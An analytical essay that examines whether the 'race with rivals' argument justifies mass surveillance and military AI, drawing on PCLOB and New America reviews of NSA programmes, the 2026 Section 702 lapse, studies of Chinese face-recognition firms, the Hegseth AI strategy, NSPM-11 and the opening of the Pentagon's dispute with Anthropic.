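The defence that everyone spies was a reply to European governments, which had learned that the NSA was listening to them. Obama, speaking in Tanzania on 1 July, said that people in European capitals were interested in his talking points too. In October, after reports that the NSA had monitored the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, a congressman asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether allies spied on American leaders. "Absolutely," said Clapper, who compared the outrage to the feigned shock about gambling in the film *Casablanca*. That may be a fair answer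 to Merkel, but it doesn't justify keeping the phone records of ordinary Americans.

Obama refused to "unilaterally disarm" in January 2014, when the NSA had already been collecting phone records in bulk for more than twelve years. The order of events suggests that the argument about rivals helped to defend the programmes after their exposure but had little to do with the decision to start them.

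Russia and China could now make the same argument with the United States as the rival. In May 2014, a week after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, a Chinese state research centre published a report on American worldwide surveillance. In March 2015, Obama objected to a draft Chinese counter-terrorism law that would have forced technology companies to hand over encryption keys. Fu Ying, a spokeswoman for China's parliament, replied that the American and British governments had made similar demands of companies for years.

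Russian legislators called for "digital sovereignty" after the disclosures. In July 2014 Vladimir Putin signed a law requiring companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers inside Russia. Its supporters presented it as protection from foreign spies, but it also made the data easy for the Russian security services to obtain.

Russia and China were monitoring communications before Snowden's disclosures. Russia's interception system, SORM, dates from the 1990s, and China was already filtering and monitoring its internet by the early 2000s. The independence premise therefore looks sound here, because American surveillance was not the reason either country watched its citizens. But the NSA programmes gave both governments a better excuse and made it harder for American officials to object to new controls.

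### China as the reason

Competition with China became a standard argument against limits on face recognition before most Americans had heard of the Chinese companies that supplied the technology. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about the company's handling of personal data. He accepted that face recognition should require special consent, but said American companies had to be able to innovate in such areas "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

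Facebook would scan the faces of its own users, and the loss Zuckerberg warned of was commercial. A photograph of his notes for the hearing shows he had prepared a similar line about China in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook. In 2021 his company shut down its face-recognition system anyway and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

A set of slides from May 2019 for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) contains a more developed argument. Congress had created the commission to advise it on AI and defence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the slides by suing the commission. EPIC's announcement (2020) highlighted the phrase "Mass surveillance is a killer application" and a remark that "having streets carpeted with cameras is good infrastructure for smart cities".

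Both quotations are accurate, but they sound more like a proposal than they do in the slides. In NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), the first appears in an account of how Chinese AI companies earn their money. The account runs as follows:

1. Chinese police forces and other government bodies buy face and voice recognition from companies such as SenseTime, Yitu and iFlyTek.
2. These contracts cover the high fixed cost of developing the software.
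3. The companies can then sell it cheaply for other uses, such as office doors and payments.
4. The state also supplies data that a private company could hardly collect, including a database that purportedly holds more than a billion faces.
5. Wider use brings improvements, so China could "leap ahead in image recognition and biometrics".

If this is right, a rival's surveillance of its own citizens affects other countries because it makes the rival better at AI. This argument supports the advantage premise, which is usually the weakest part of the case for domestic surveillance. But the slides contain no estimate of how much the police contracts improved Chinese AI, or of how much that would matter to anyone's security. The author also wrote that it was "too soon to say what will happen", since most advanced research was still happening in the West and many of China's centrally planned projects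 had failed.

The surveillance slides do not recommend that the United States copy China. They list ways Chinese social scoring could become "draconian", but also argue that Western reporting had exaggerated the system as it then stood. Another slide calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI norms.

EPIC describes the presentation as "unattributed", but someone at Google probably wrote at least part of it. The author writes in the first person about "my predictions", uses links in the style of Google's internal web addresses and worries about Indian customers who "never touch Google". The commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had once run the company. The slides were background material for the commission, not one of its findings. In its 2021 final report, the commission called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent".

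Since July 2024, a temporary act has given the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services more freedom to investigate "countries with an offensive cyber programme", a phrase that appears in the act's title. Ministers mainly had Russia and China in mind. They argued that foreign hackers changed their methods quickly while Dutch officers waited for prior approval. The act therefore makes it easier to explore the traffic on internet cables, which also carry ordinary people's messages, and moves some of the oversight from before an operation to during it.

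Russian and Chinese hacking of Dutch networks was the actual reason for this measure. As with the laser that protects a base from drones, the threat is what matters, and the measure addresses it fairly directly because intercepted traffic can reveal an attack.

### Section 702

The 2008 American law raises the same issue on a larger scale. Its central provision, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, allows surveillance without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explain how it works:

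1. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the programme's scope and rules for up to a year at a time.
2. Intelligence agencies choose the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States. There were an estimated 349,823 of them in 2025.
3. The agencies give a target's phone number or email address to American communications companies, which must hand over the target's messages.
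4. If an American has written to the target, the agencies get those messages too. They call this incidental collection.
5. The FBI and other agencies can later search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant.

This is mass surveillance, even though the agencies pick their targets before they collect anything and so aren't doing bulk collection in the strict sense. A target need only be likely to have useful foreign intelligence, and the people who write to targets may have done nothing to attract suspicion.

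Most of the fight in Congress is about FBI searches for Americans. These fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, which supports a warrant requirement, told the Senate that the true number may be much higher because the FBI has not kept track of all its searches.

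China featured heavily in the debate before Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, defended it as a vital tool against Chinese hackers and warned that giving it up would be a form of unilateral disarmament. Obama had used the same metaphor ten years earlier, but it doesn't fit well. Disarmament is unilateral when the other side keeps the same weapon, and Section 702 would be just as useful if China abolished its own surveillance agencies but left its hackers at work. Wray was really arguing that China posed a grave threat, which is no weaker a reason for keeping Section 702.

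The claim about rivals was a better argument for renewing the law than for rejecting a warrant rule, since the agencies could still collect Chinese hackers' messages under such a rule. The FBI replied that it often searches for American companies to find and warn victims of hacking, and that it could not get a warrant against a victim it did not suspect of a crime. Critics could meet that objection by proposing an exception for victims. CSIS's *Section 702* argues on purely legal grounds that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to obtain a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority.

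In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed the law for two years. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, credits the 2024 act with more than 50 reforms to protect civil liberties. Goitein points out that it also greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

The next renewal failed. In April 2026 the House passed a bill that added controls on searches and set prison terms of up to five years for intentional misuse. WYSU (2026) reported that the bill had no chance in the Senate because Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension.

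President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) reported that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, because they feared he would use the information against Americans. According to The Washington Times (2026), the appointment ended a deal for a three-year renewal that leading Democrats said had enough votes. In June the House voted 218 to 198 against even a three-week extension.

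Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance did not stop. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets an approval run its full term, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over messages, though *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some legislators worried about a challenge in court. The lapse so far provides no evidence of what happens when the United States gives up the capability. It did reduce the pressure on Congress, and a month later *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (Roll Call, 2026) found little sign of a rush to restore the law.

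In November the attorney general and the heads of the CIA and national intelligence asked Congress to restore it, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and American troops abroad. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan. Himes and Senator Mark Warner wanted to act before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. Congress had still not settled the matter in early December.

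In 2026, supporters of Section 702 again mostly cited the threat and the programme's usefulness. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Himes lists the targets as "spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders, and hackers", which covers Chinese agents but does not depend on a race with China.

The Democrats who changed sides over Pulte still saw these threats the same way, but they had changed their minds about how much harm the surveillance could do, because that depends on who controls the stored private messages. AI could increase the harm. EPIC (2026) objects that the government now wants to use AI on Section 702 data and on records bought from data brokers, which together may cover millions of Americans. Limiting how often FBI officers search for someone by name would offer little protection if software could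 look for patterns across the whole collection.

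## Did surveillance bring the advantage claimed for it?

Officials say that surveillance gives their country an advantage by stopping attacks and exposing what hostile states are doing. Some commentators add that it produces better AI, because a government that records its citizens has more data to train it on. Investigators with access to secret files have tested the security claim in some detail. The AI claim has support from a few economic studies, but much of it is asserted without evidence.

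### The American phone records

Two weeks after Snowden's first disclosures, Obama said in Berlin that the NSA's programmes had averted at least 50 threats. Keith Alexander, the agency's director, gave Congress a similar figure. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said the programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a paper from the Washington think tank New America, collects these statements.

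Intelligence agencies had listed 54 events to which the phone records or surveillance under Section 702, the law on watching foreigners through American companies, had contributed. Only twelve involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism powers, examined those twelve using classified briefings and files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted Under Section 215* (2014) remains the most detailed public test of what bulk collection achieved.

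An analyst started from one suspicious number, looked up every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and then repeated the step once more. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps would reach a million phones. The FBI could already demand a suspect's records from a phone company without going to a judge, but the records might take days to arrive, usually showed only direct contacts, and might go back only 18 months. A search of the NSA's database was nearly instant and went back five years. PCLOB therefore looked for cases in which the extra speed, reach or history had mattered. It sorted the twelve successes by what the records had contributed, placing some in more than one category.

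| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Gave the FBI quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

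Officials most often cited a plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi, to Colorado and followed him to New York, where he learned of the surveillance and abandoned the plan. The phone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice the FBI had already identified. The surveillance that helped stop this attack targeted one foreign suspect's email.

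The single case involving an unknown suspect was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it was tracking. A court later convicted him and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. According to New America, he had sent $8,500, and the FBI waited two months after the tip before tapping his phone, which suggests that speed mattered little in this case. PCLOB thought that agents might well have found him anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal. It added that the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's role in the case.

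PCLOB also rejected Obama's defense of the database based on a call that the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar made from San Diego to a safe house in Yemen. By early 2000 the CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, but it neither told the FBI nor put him on a watchlist. In San Diego he was living with a long-time FBI informant. The agencies had failed to share what they knew. The NSA was also already listening to the safe house, so it could have found out who was calling without the whole country's records.

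PCLOB concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". A month earlier, Obama's review group had found that it "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute.

Two of PCLOB's five members opposed ending the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that it could be worth keeping even if it had never yet stopped an attack, just as a household keeps its insurance after a year without a fire. That principle is reasonable, and PCLOB's majority accepted part of it, writing that intelligence is cumulative and that a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. But the programme was worth keeping only if it added something that existing tools did not. The majority looked for results that ordinary, targeted requests for records could not have produced, and found almost none in seven years.

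New America reached a similar result using court records and press reports. It studied 225 people whom American authorities had charged with terrorism, or killed, since September 2001, and examined how each investigation began. The phone records helped to start at most 1.8% of the cases (four people, presumably Moalin and his co-defendants). Section 702 played a role in 4.4% (ten people), and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3% (three people). Informants, tips from the public and other conventional methods started most of the rest.

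These figures are incomplete, because in 62 cases, or 28%, the researchers could not tell what had started the investigation. In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, Benjamin Wittes (2014), the editor of the legal site Lawfare, argued that a list of Americans was the wrong place to look for the NSA's successes because the agency looks for foreigners. He added that its best work might stop something overseas and never reach an American court, and that when it does help the FBI, both agencies try to hide it. Twenty-four of the 105 incidents in the data also took place before 2006, when the phone programme took its later legal form.

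Wittes also thought it was a mistake to consider only how cases begin. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, for example, investigators needed to know whether the bombers had accomplices abroad, and phone records could help. PCLOB gave credit for this kind of help in the five cases in the second row of the table, but doubted that it justified keeping everyone's records, since those cases turned out to involve no threat to the United States.

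His objections seriously weaken New America's figure for Section 702. They weaken its figure for the phone records much less, because the NSA kept those records to find terrorists' contacts inside the United States, and a list of people prosecuted there is a reasonable place to look for those contacts.

### After the programme ended

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, and bulk collection stopped at the end of that November. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a suspicious number. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) describes the law as permitting collection only in strictly limited ways and under a court order. Even so, the NSA received more than 500 million records, including duplicates, from about 40 targets in 2017.

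In 2018 the agency found that companies had been sending it records it had no right to hold. It deleted everything it had collected under the new law, and by early 2019 it had stopped using the programme. PCLOB found in a 2020 review that the programme had cost at least $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million for each, and that only two of the reports had given the FBI new information. One led agents to look into somebody and then drop the matter, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

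Two members wrote that "the game is not worth the candle", although they thought a better-designed programme with fewer legal restrictions might succeed. They blamed part of the low yield on changes in technology. A database of phone calls misses conversations held through internet apps. Covering those apps would require the government to collect much more data, so a better programme would also be more intrusive.

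The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to make the power permanent, months after the NSA had stopped using it. Like Michael in his answer about a written promise, the administration was arguing for keeping an option available. Congress let the power lapse in March 2020.

On 2 December 2015, days after the bulk programme ended, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and some senators called for the database to return. In June 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. At the time these were the two deadliest jihadist attacks in the country since 2001, so a simple comparison of the years before and after would make ending the programme look like a disaster.

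The details of the attacks suggest that the loss of the phone records database did not cause them. The San Bernardino couple had prepared their attack while the database was still running, and it raised no alarm. The FBI had already investigated the Orlando gunman and closed the case, so it did not need phone records to identify him. During the same months, Islamic State was urging sympathisers to attack wherever they lived, which is another possible explanation for the attacks. No public inquiry appears to have traced an attack to the missing records, though attacks are too rare for their number to reveal a small loss of security.

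### Surveillance aimed at foreign targets

In July 2014 PCLOB reached a very different verdict in its second report, on Section 702. The Board found about 30 cases in which the surveillance had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it had helped an existing investigation. Most of these cases had no connection to the United States. The Board and its access to secret files were the same for both reports, so the difference in verdicts must come mainly from the programmes. Section 702 yields the messages of chosen foreign targets, whereas the phone database held only call records, nearly all of them for people of no interest.

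PCLOB returned to Section 702 in 2023. All five members wanted Congress to renew it because of its value, as Lawfare reported, and all five wanted better oversight, but they agreed on little else. A three-member majority wanted the government to get a court's approval before accessing the results of its searches for Americans, which the other two members did not want.

By the time of the next review, President Trump had removed the board's Democratic members and only Beth Williams, who had been in the minority in 2023, was left. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is a staff report from that April. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that favours the programme, summarised it approvingly and stressed that searches for Americans had helped to stop threats to lives and infrastructure. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs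 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups doubted the report's validity. The staff may well have described their cases correctly, but the members who had demanded stronger evidence for those searches were no longer on the board to question the staff's account.

The staff also pointed to how often the president's daily briefings draw on Section 702. This measures how much officials use the source, not how much they would lose without it, because a briefing item can be minor or available from elsewhere. PCLOB's comparison of the phone records with what the FBI already knew was a stricter test, and nobody has published a similar one for the whole of Section 702.

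Some cases are persuasive, and a few involve a rival state. According to the FBI, searches of Section 702 data showed that Chinese hackers had broken into the network of a major American transport hub, and the bureau was able to tell the operators which weakness to fix. This is direct evidence that spying on foreign hackers can bring the claimed advantage, but it doesn't support collecting the phone records of people who travel through the hub.

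### Why Britain's review came out differently

British agencies had similar bulk powers, and in 2016 the government asked David Anderson, a barrister who was then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether they needed them. Anderson had a small security-cleared team and about 60 case studies from the agencies. He considered four powers:

1. intercepting communications in bulk, mainly those of people overseas;
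2. obtaining phone and internet records in bulk from companies;
3. hacking large numbers of devices abroad;
4. holding databases about people most of whom are of no interest, such as travel records.

He found a proven case for three of them. For bulk hacking, which the agencies had not yet used, he found a distinct but unproven case. Where other methods existed, he thought they were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

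The power over phone records is the difficult case, because it closely resembled the American programme that PCLOB had found nearly worthless. Both covered a whole population at home, so the difference between foreign and domestic targets, which explains much of the gap between the two American programmes, cannot explain why these two were judged so differently. But the agencies used their data very differently. In 2012 the NSA searched from fewer than 300 starting numbers, and only for terrorism. MI5, the British domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to examine its data in 2015. It also kept the records for 12 months, compared with five years at the NSA. Investigators who use a tool every day have more chances to benefit from it, although heavy use can also mean that they use it too readily.

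PCLOB and Anderson were also answering different questions. Anderson's terms of reference covered whether the powers worked and whether anything else would do the same job, but not whether the benefit was worth the intrusion. PCLOB did weigh benefit against intrusion, and it demanded "a strong showing of efficacy" from any programme that recorded the calls of nearly every American. Anderson therefore tested only the race argument's advantage premise, while PCLOB tested the cost premise as well. So his report contradicts PCLOB less than it seems to, and a British minister who cites it as proof that the powers are justified is claiming more than Anderson did.

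Access to secret files matters less than one might expect. PCLOB had access and New America did not, yet they agreed about the phone records. They differed over Section 702, where many of the successes took place abroad and never came before an American court. The agencies could conceivably have hidden a major success of the phone programme from PCLOB, but they were trying to save the programme at the time and had a strong reason to present their best cases.

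Deterrence is harder to rule out, because a plotter who stays off the phone for fear of the NSA leaves no file to review. The delay and inconvenience to him might be useful, but the NSA might have gained more by listening to the calls he would otherwise have made. In one of the few measurements of surveillance's effect on behaviour, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Snowden's disclosures. Most of those readers had presumably broken no law, so the drop is more clearly a harm than a benefit.

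### Does watching citizens produce better AI?

In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that if data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia. The NSCAI slides of 2019 made a narrower claim, about police contracts and face recognition, without an estimate of the effect. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have since gone some way towards providing one, in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. Their method was roughly this:

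1. They searched a database of nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that went to face-recognition companies.
2. They used official software registrations to count each company's new products and to separate those for government from those for commercial customers.
3. They used the number of surveillance cameras in an area to estimate how much video the local police could share.
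4. They compared companies' output before and after a contract, and compared contracts from police forces with many cameras with contracts from forces with few.

The study is convincing because its last step compares data-rich contracts with contracts from police forces that had few cameras and so supplied much less video. Both kinds bring a company money and prestige, which could increase its output even without the data. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to produce substantially more commercial software than the others, which suggests that the data itself helped.

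In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the three economists and Andrew Kao matched the contracts with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest and found that local police bought more face recognition in the months after a protest. Companies that won such contracts produced about 49% more software in the next two years than before. That figure includes the effect of the contract money as well as the data. The economists could not directly measure whether the cameras reduced protest, but weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology.

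There is good evidence for one step in the argument, that surveillance of Chinese citizens helped Chinese companies make more face-recognition products. But the studies count products without assessing how good they are or whether an army could use them. They also compare Chinese companies only with one another. NEC, a Japanese company, has repeatedly come first in the American government's tests of face-recognition accuracy without anything like China's police cameras to draw on. Clearview AI, an American company, gathered billions of faces by copying photographs from the public web. This is also mass surveillance as defined here, but it didn't require a government to film its citizens.

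In *Messier than Oil* (2020), Husanjot Chahal and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that China's vast store of consumer data will give it much of an edge in weapons. They argue that data is unlike oil because one kind cannot substitute for another. Training a system to recognise shoppers' faces teaches it almost nothing about the sound of a submarine. Military AI needs cleaned and labelled data from military sensors, which the United States has had decades of operations to collect. Simulation can also replace some of this data.

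Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, had earlier objected to comparing countries' data by total amount alone. His *Much Ado About Data* (2019) breaks the comparison into quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. China does well on depth, since one app there may record how a person shops, travels and pays, while America does well on diversity because its companies serve people all over the world. Diversity matters because a face-recognition system trained mostly on Chinese faces, for example, may do badly elsewhere.

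The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist James Waldo attacked the idea more broadly in *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies* (2019). They noted that it is convenient for anyone who wants to justify government or corporate surveillance. They also thought it was out of date, because researchers were finding ways to train AI with less data about people. One example from that period is AlphaZero, a program from the British company DeepMind, which became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They were only partly right, because the language models that followed needed far more data than earlier systems, though mostly of a different kind.

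A language model learns first from text. When the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025, it said they had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, taken largely from web pages and documents and supplemented with material written by earlier models. Alibaba runs some of the world's largest shopping sites, so it would have had plenty of records of people's behaviour if those were the key ingredient. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the American embargo on advanced chips. Companies keep much about their data secret, but street-camera footage or a list of phone calls would teach a model little about proving a theorem or fixing a program.

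Records of how people use AI are more valuable. Several companies train new models on their customers' conversations, and a model probably learns more from an AI agent's attempts at real office work than from another billion web pages. But companies get these records from their customers, and American companies have customers in most of the world. A government that wanted more of this data would do better to help its companies attract users than to put up cameras.

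Heavy surveillance may even make some data worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang studied AI systems that censor Chinese social media and found that they became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased. People who know the state is watching avoid saying what they think, so their posts contain less information about their views for training a model. Adding more of the same data did not easily solve the problem, but text from freer countries helped.

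The claim about AI therefore holds best where the surveillance and the product are nearly the same thing, as with recognising faces in video. It may also hold for some military tasks, such as picking out a person or a vehicle in drone footage, though nobody has published a measurement of this. The evidence is against the claim for the general-purpose models that politicians usually mean when they talk about the AI race.

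AI could still make surveillance more productive than it was in 2014. The NSA's analysts had to start from a suspicious number, and they saw only who had called whom. A language model can read millions of messages in many languages and combine them with travel and bank records. A rival could do the same with stolen files. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background records of more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. AI would make these records more useful for finding spies or people to blackmail. The government could have reduced that danger by protecting the files better, but collecting similar files on ordinary Americans would have given the hackers more to steal.

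## How is the claim used to justify military AI?

American officials give the race argument as the reason to start military AI programmes, and two administrations have based policy on it. With surveillance, they mostly used the argument to defend programmes they had already started for other reasons.

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained it to officers at the National War College in Washington. He said America had to deploy AI faster than its rivals, because they were in a "persistent quest to leapfrog our military and intelligence capabilities" and were "unlikely to be bound by the same principles and responsibilities and values". He said better models would not be enough if competitors deployed theirs faster.

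However, Sullivan did not treat the rivals' behaviour as fixed. He described talks with Chinese officials in Geneva that May and wanted more dialogue to "better understand risks and counter misperceptions". If misperceptions drive part of the competition, China's actions depend partly on what it hears from Washington, and the premise that China acts independently of what the United States does is too strong.

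He also combined the argument with support for limits on how AI is used. A framework that accompanied the memorandum barred agencies from using AI, for example, to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan claimed that such rules would speed up adoption because officials are slow to use what they do not trust. He pointed out that early railway safety standards had let trains run faster. The analogy works fairly well for testing but less well for outright bans, because banning a use means giving up any benefits it would have brought.

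### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, saw much more conflict between speed and caution. On 9 January 2026 he signed a six-page memorandum on AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* adopted his view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

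Hegseth does not define "alignment". Because the passage is about cycle times, the word could mean agreement among the department's offices rather than the behaviour of AI systems. Either way, he asks his staff to accept the cost premise, and he estimates neither risk.

His orders put the idea into practice:

1. The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to install the newest models within 30 days of their public release.
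2. Anyone who refuses that office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to Emil Michael, the chief technology officer.
3. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
4. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.
5. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

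Hegseth also started seven "pace-setting projects". One, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Project leaders report monthly on how quickly they deploy, and the department will decide future funding mainly by how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. Hegseth doesn't ask for a comparable count of errors or accidents, so a manager who delays a system to fix a fault will look worse on the monthly report than one who ships it.

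The third order matters most for autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban them. Michael told CBS that law and policy already ruled out the uses Anthropic objected to, but this policy is a review procedure that the department wrote and can rewrite. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed. He never mentions the directive, and the board may leave it alone, but nothing in his memorandum exempts it.

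The public text does not name China or any other rival. Hegseth calls the change in warfare a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America. He says the United States is already ahead and has combat data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate". Being ahead is an odd reason to accept more risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where each team knows its position, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful.

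The best defence of Hegseth is that a lead in AI models is worth little to an army that takes years to install them. Commercial models go out of date in months, and Sullivan had the same worry. This is a good reason for the 30-day rule but a weaker one for treating testing as an obstacle, since commanders may have to withdraw a system that fails in the field and will trust the next one less.

### The presidential memorandum

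On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) begins with the moral form of the race argument, that competitors went on deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while earlier administrations held back. But Trump's stated goal, "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", goes well beyond keeping up. A Chinese planner who reads that has a reason to build faster, and can make the race argument with America as the rival. The more seriously Washington pursues such a goal, the less it can assume that China's programme would be the same whatever America did.

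The provisions on suppliers have drawn the most attention. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year. Agencies are to bring in models from several companies at once to avoid depending on one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies in May to put their systems on its classified networks.

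These terms would make sense even without a race. A military whose enemies had no AI would still not want a supplier to be able to switch off its software during a battle.

The memorandum bars national security agencies from developing or using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban adds little to existing law and does not restrict the legal purchase of location records, a practice that worried Amodei. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

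*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate, milder assessments by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, because both presidents made human commanders accountable for what AI does. He doubts that everyone will trust this White House to follow its own text. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once the military has it, but not who may decide what the system can lawfully do, a decision he wants Congress to make.

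The memorandum's deadline for updating directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, was 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so nobody outside it can yet tell whether the update will loosen the reviews, tighten them or just make them easier to understand. Horowitz thinks technological change alone justifies an update.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

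Hegseth relied more on recent wars than on forecasts when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that he learned from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that an army needs an organisation that can adapt quickly. The command would bring buyers, engineers and soldiers together and spread drones and robots across all the services.

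The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November under which the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. A command of this kind needs legislation, but the memorandum states that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

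This argument is stronger than a general warning about China, because anyone can check what drones have done in Ukraine. But it mainly supports buying cheap drones in large numbers and changing them often. The command's mission covers "unmanned capabilities" of every kind, including remotely piloted aircraft, and an army can follow Ukraine's example of adapting its drones without letting any of them choose targets.

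The mission statement also refers to "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. By Jervis's reasoning, the command will intensify an arms race if it makes attacking with drones cheaper than stopping them, and ease one if it makes drones cheaper to shoot down. Hegseth named the team preparing the command Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Vincent observes that France went on to win the war, so an advantage in weapons may not last.

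### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule led to the dispute with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave the company a top-secret clearance and then, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

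That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei objected to the weapons use on practical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance the law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

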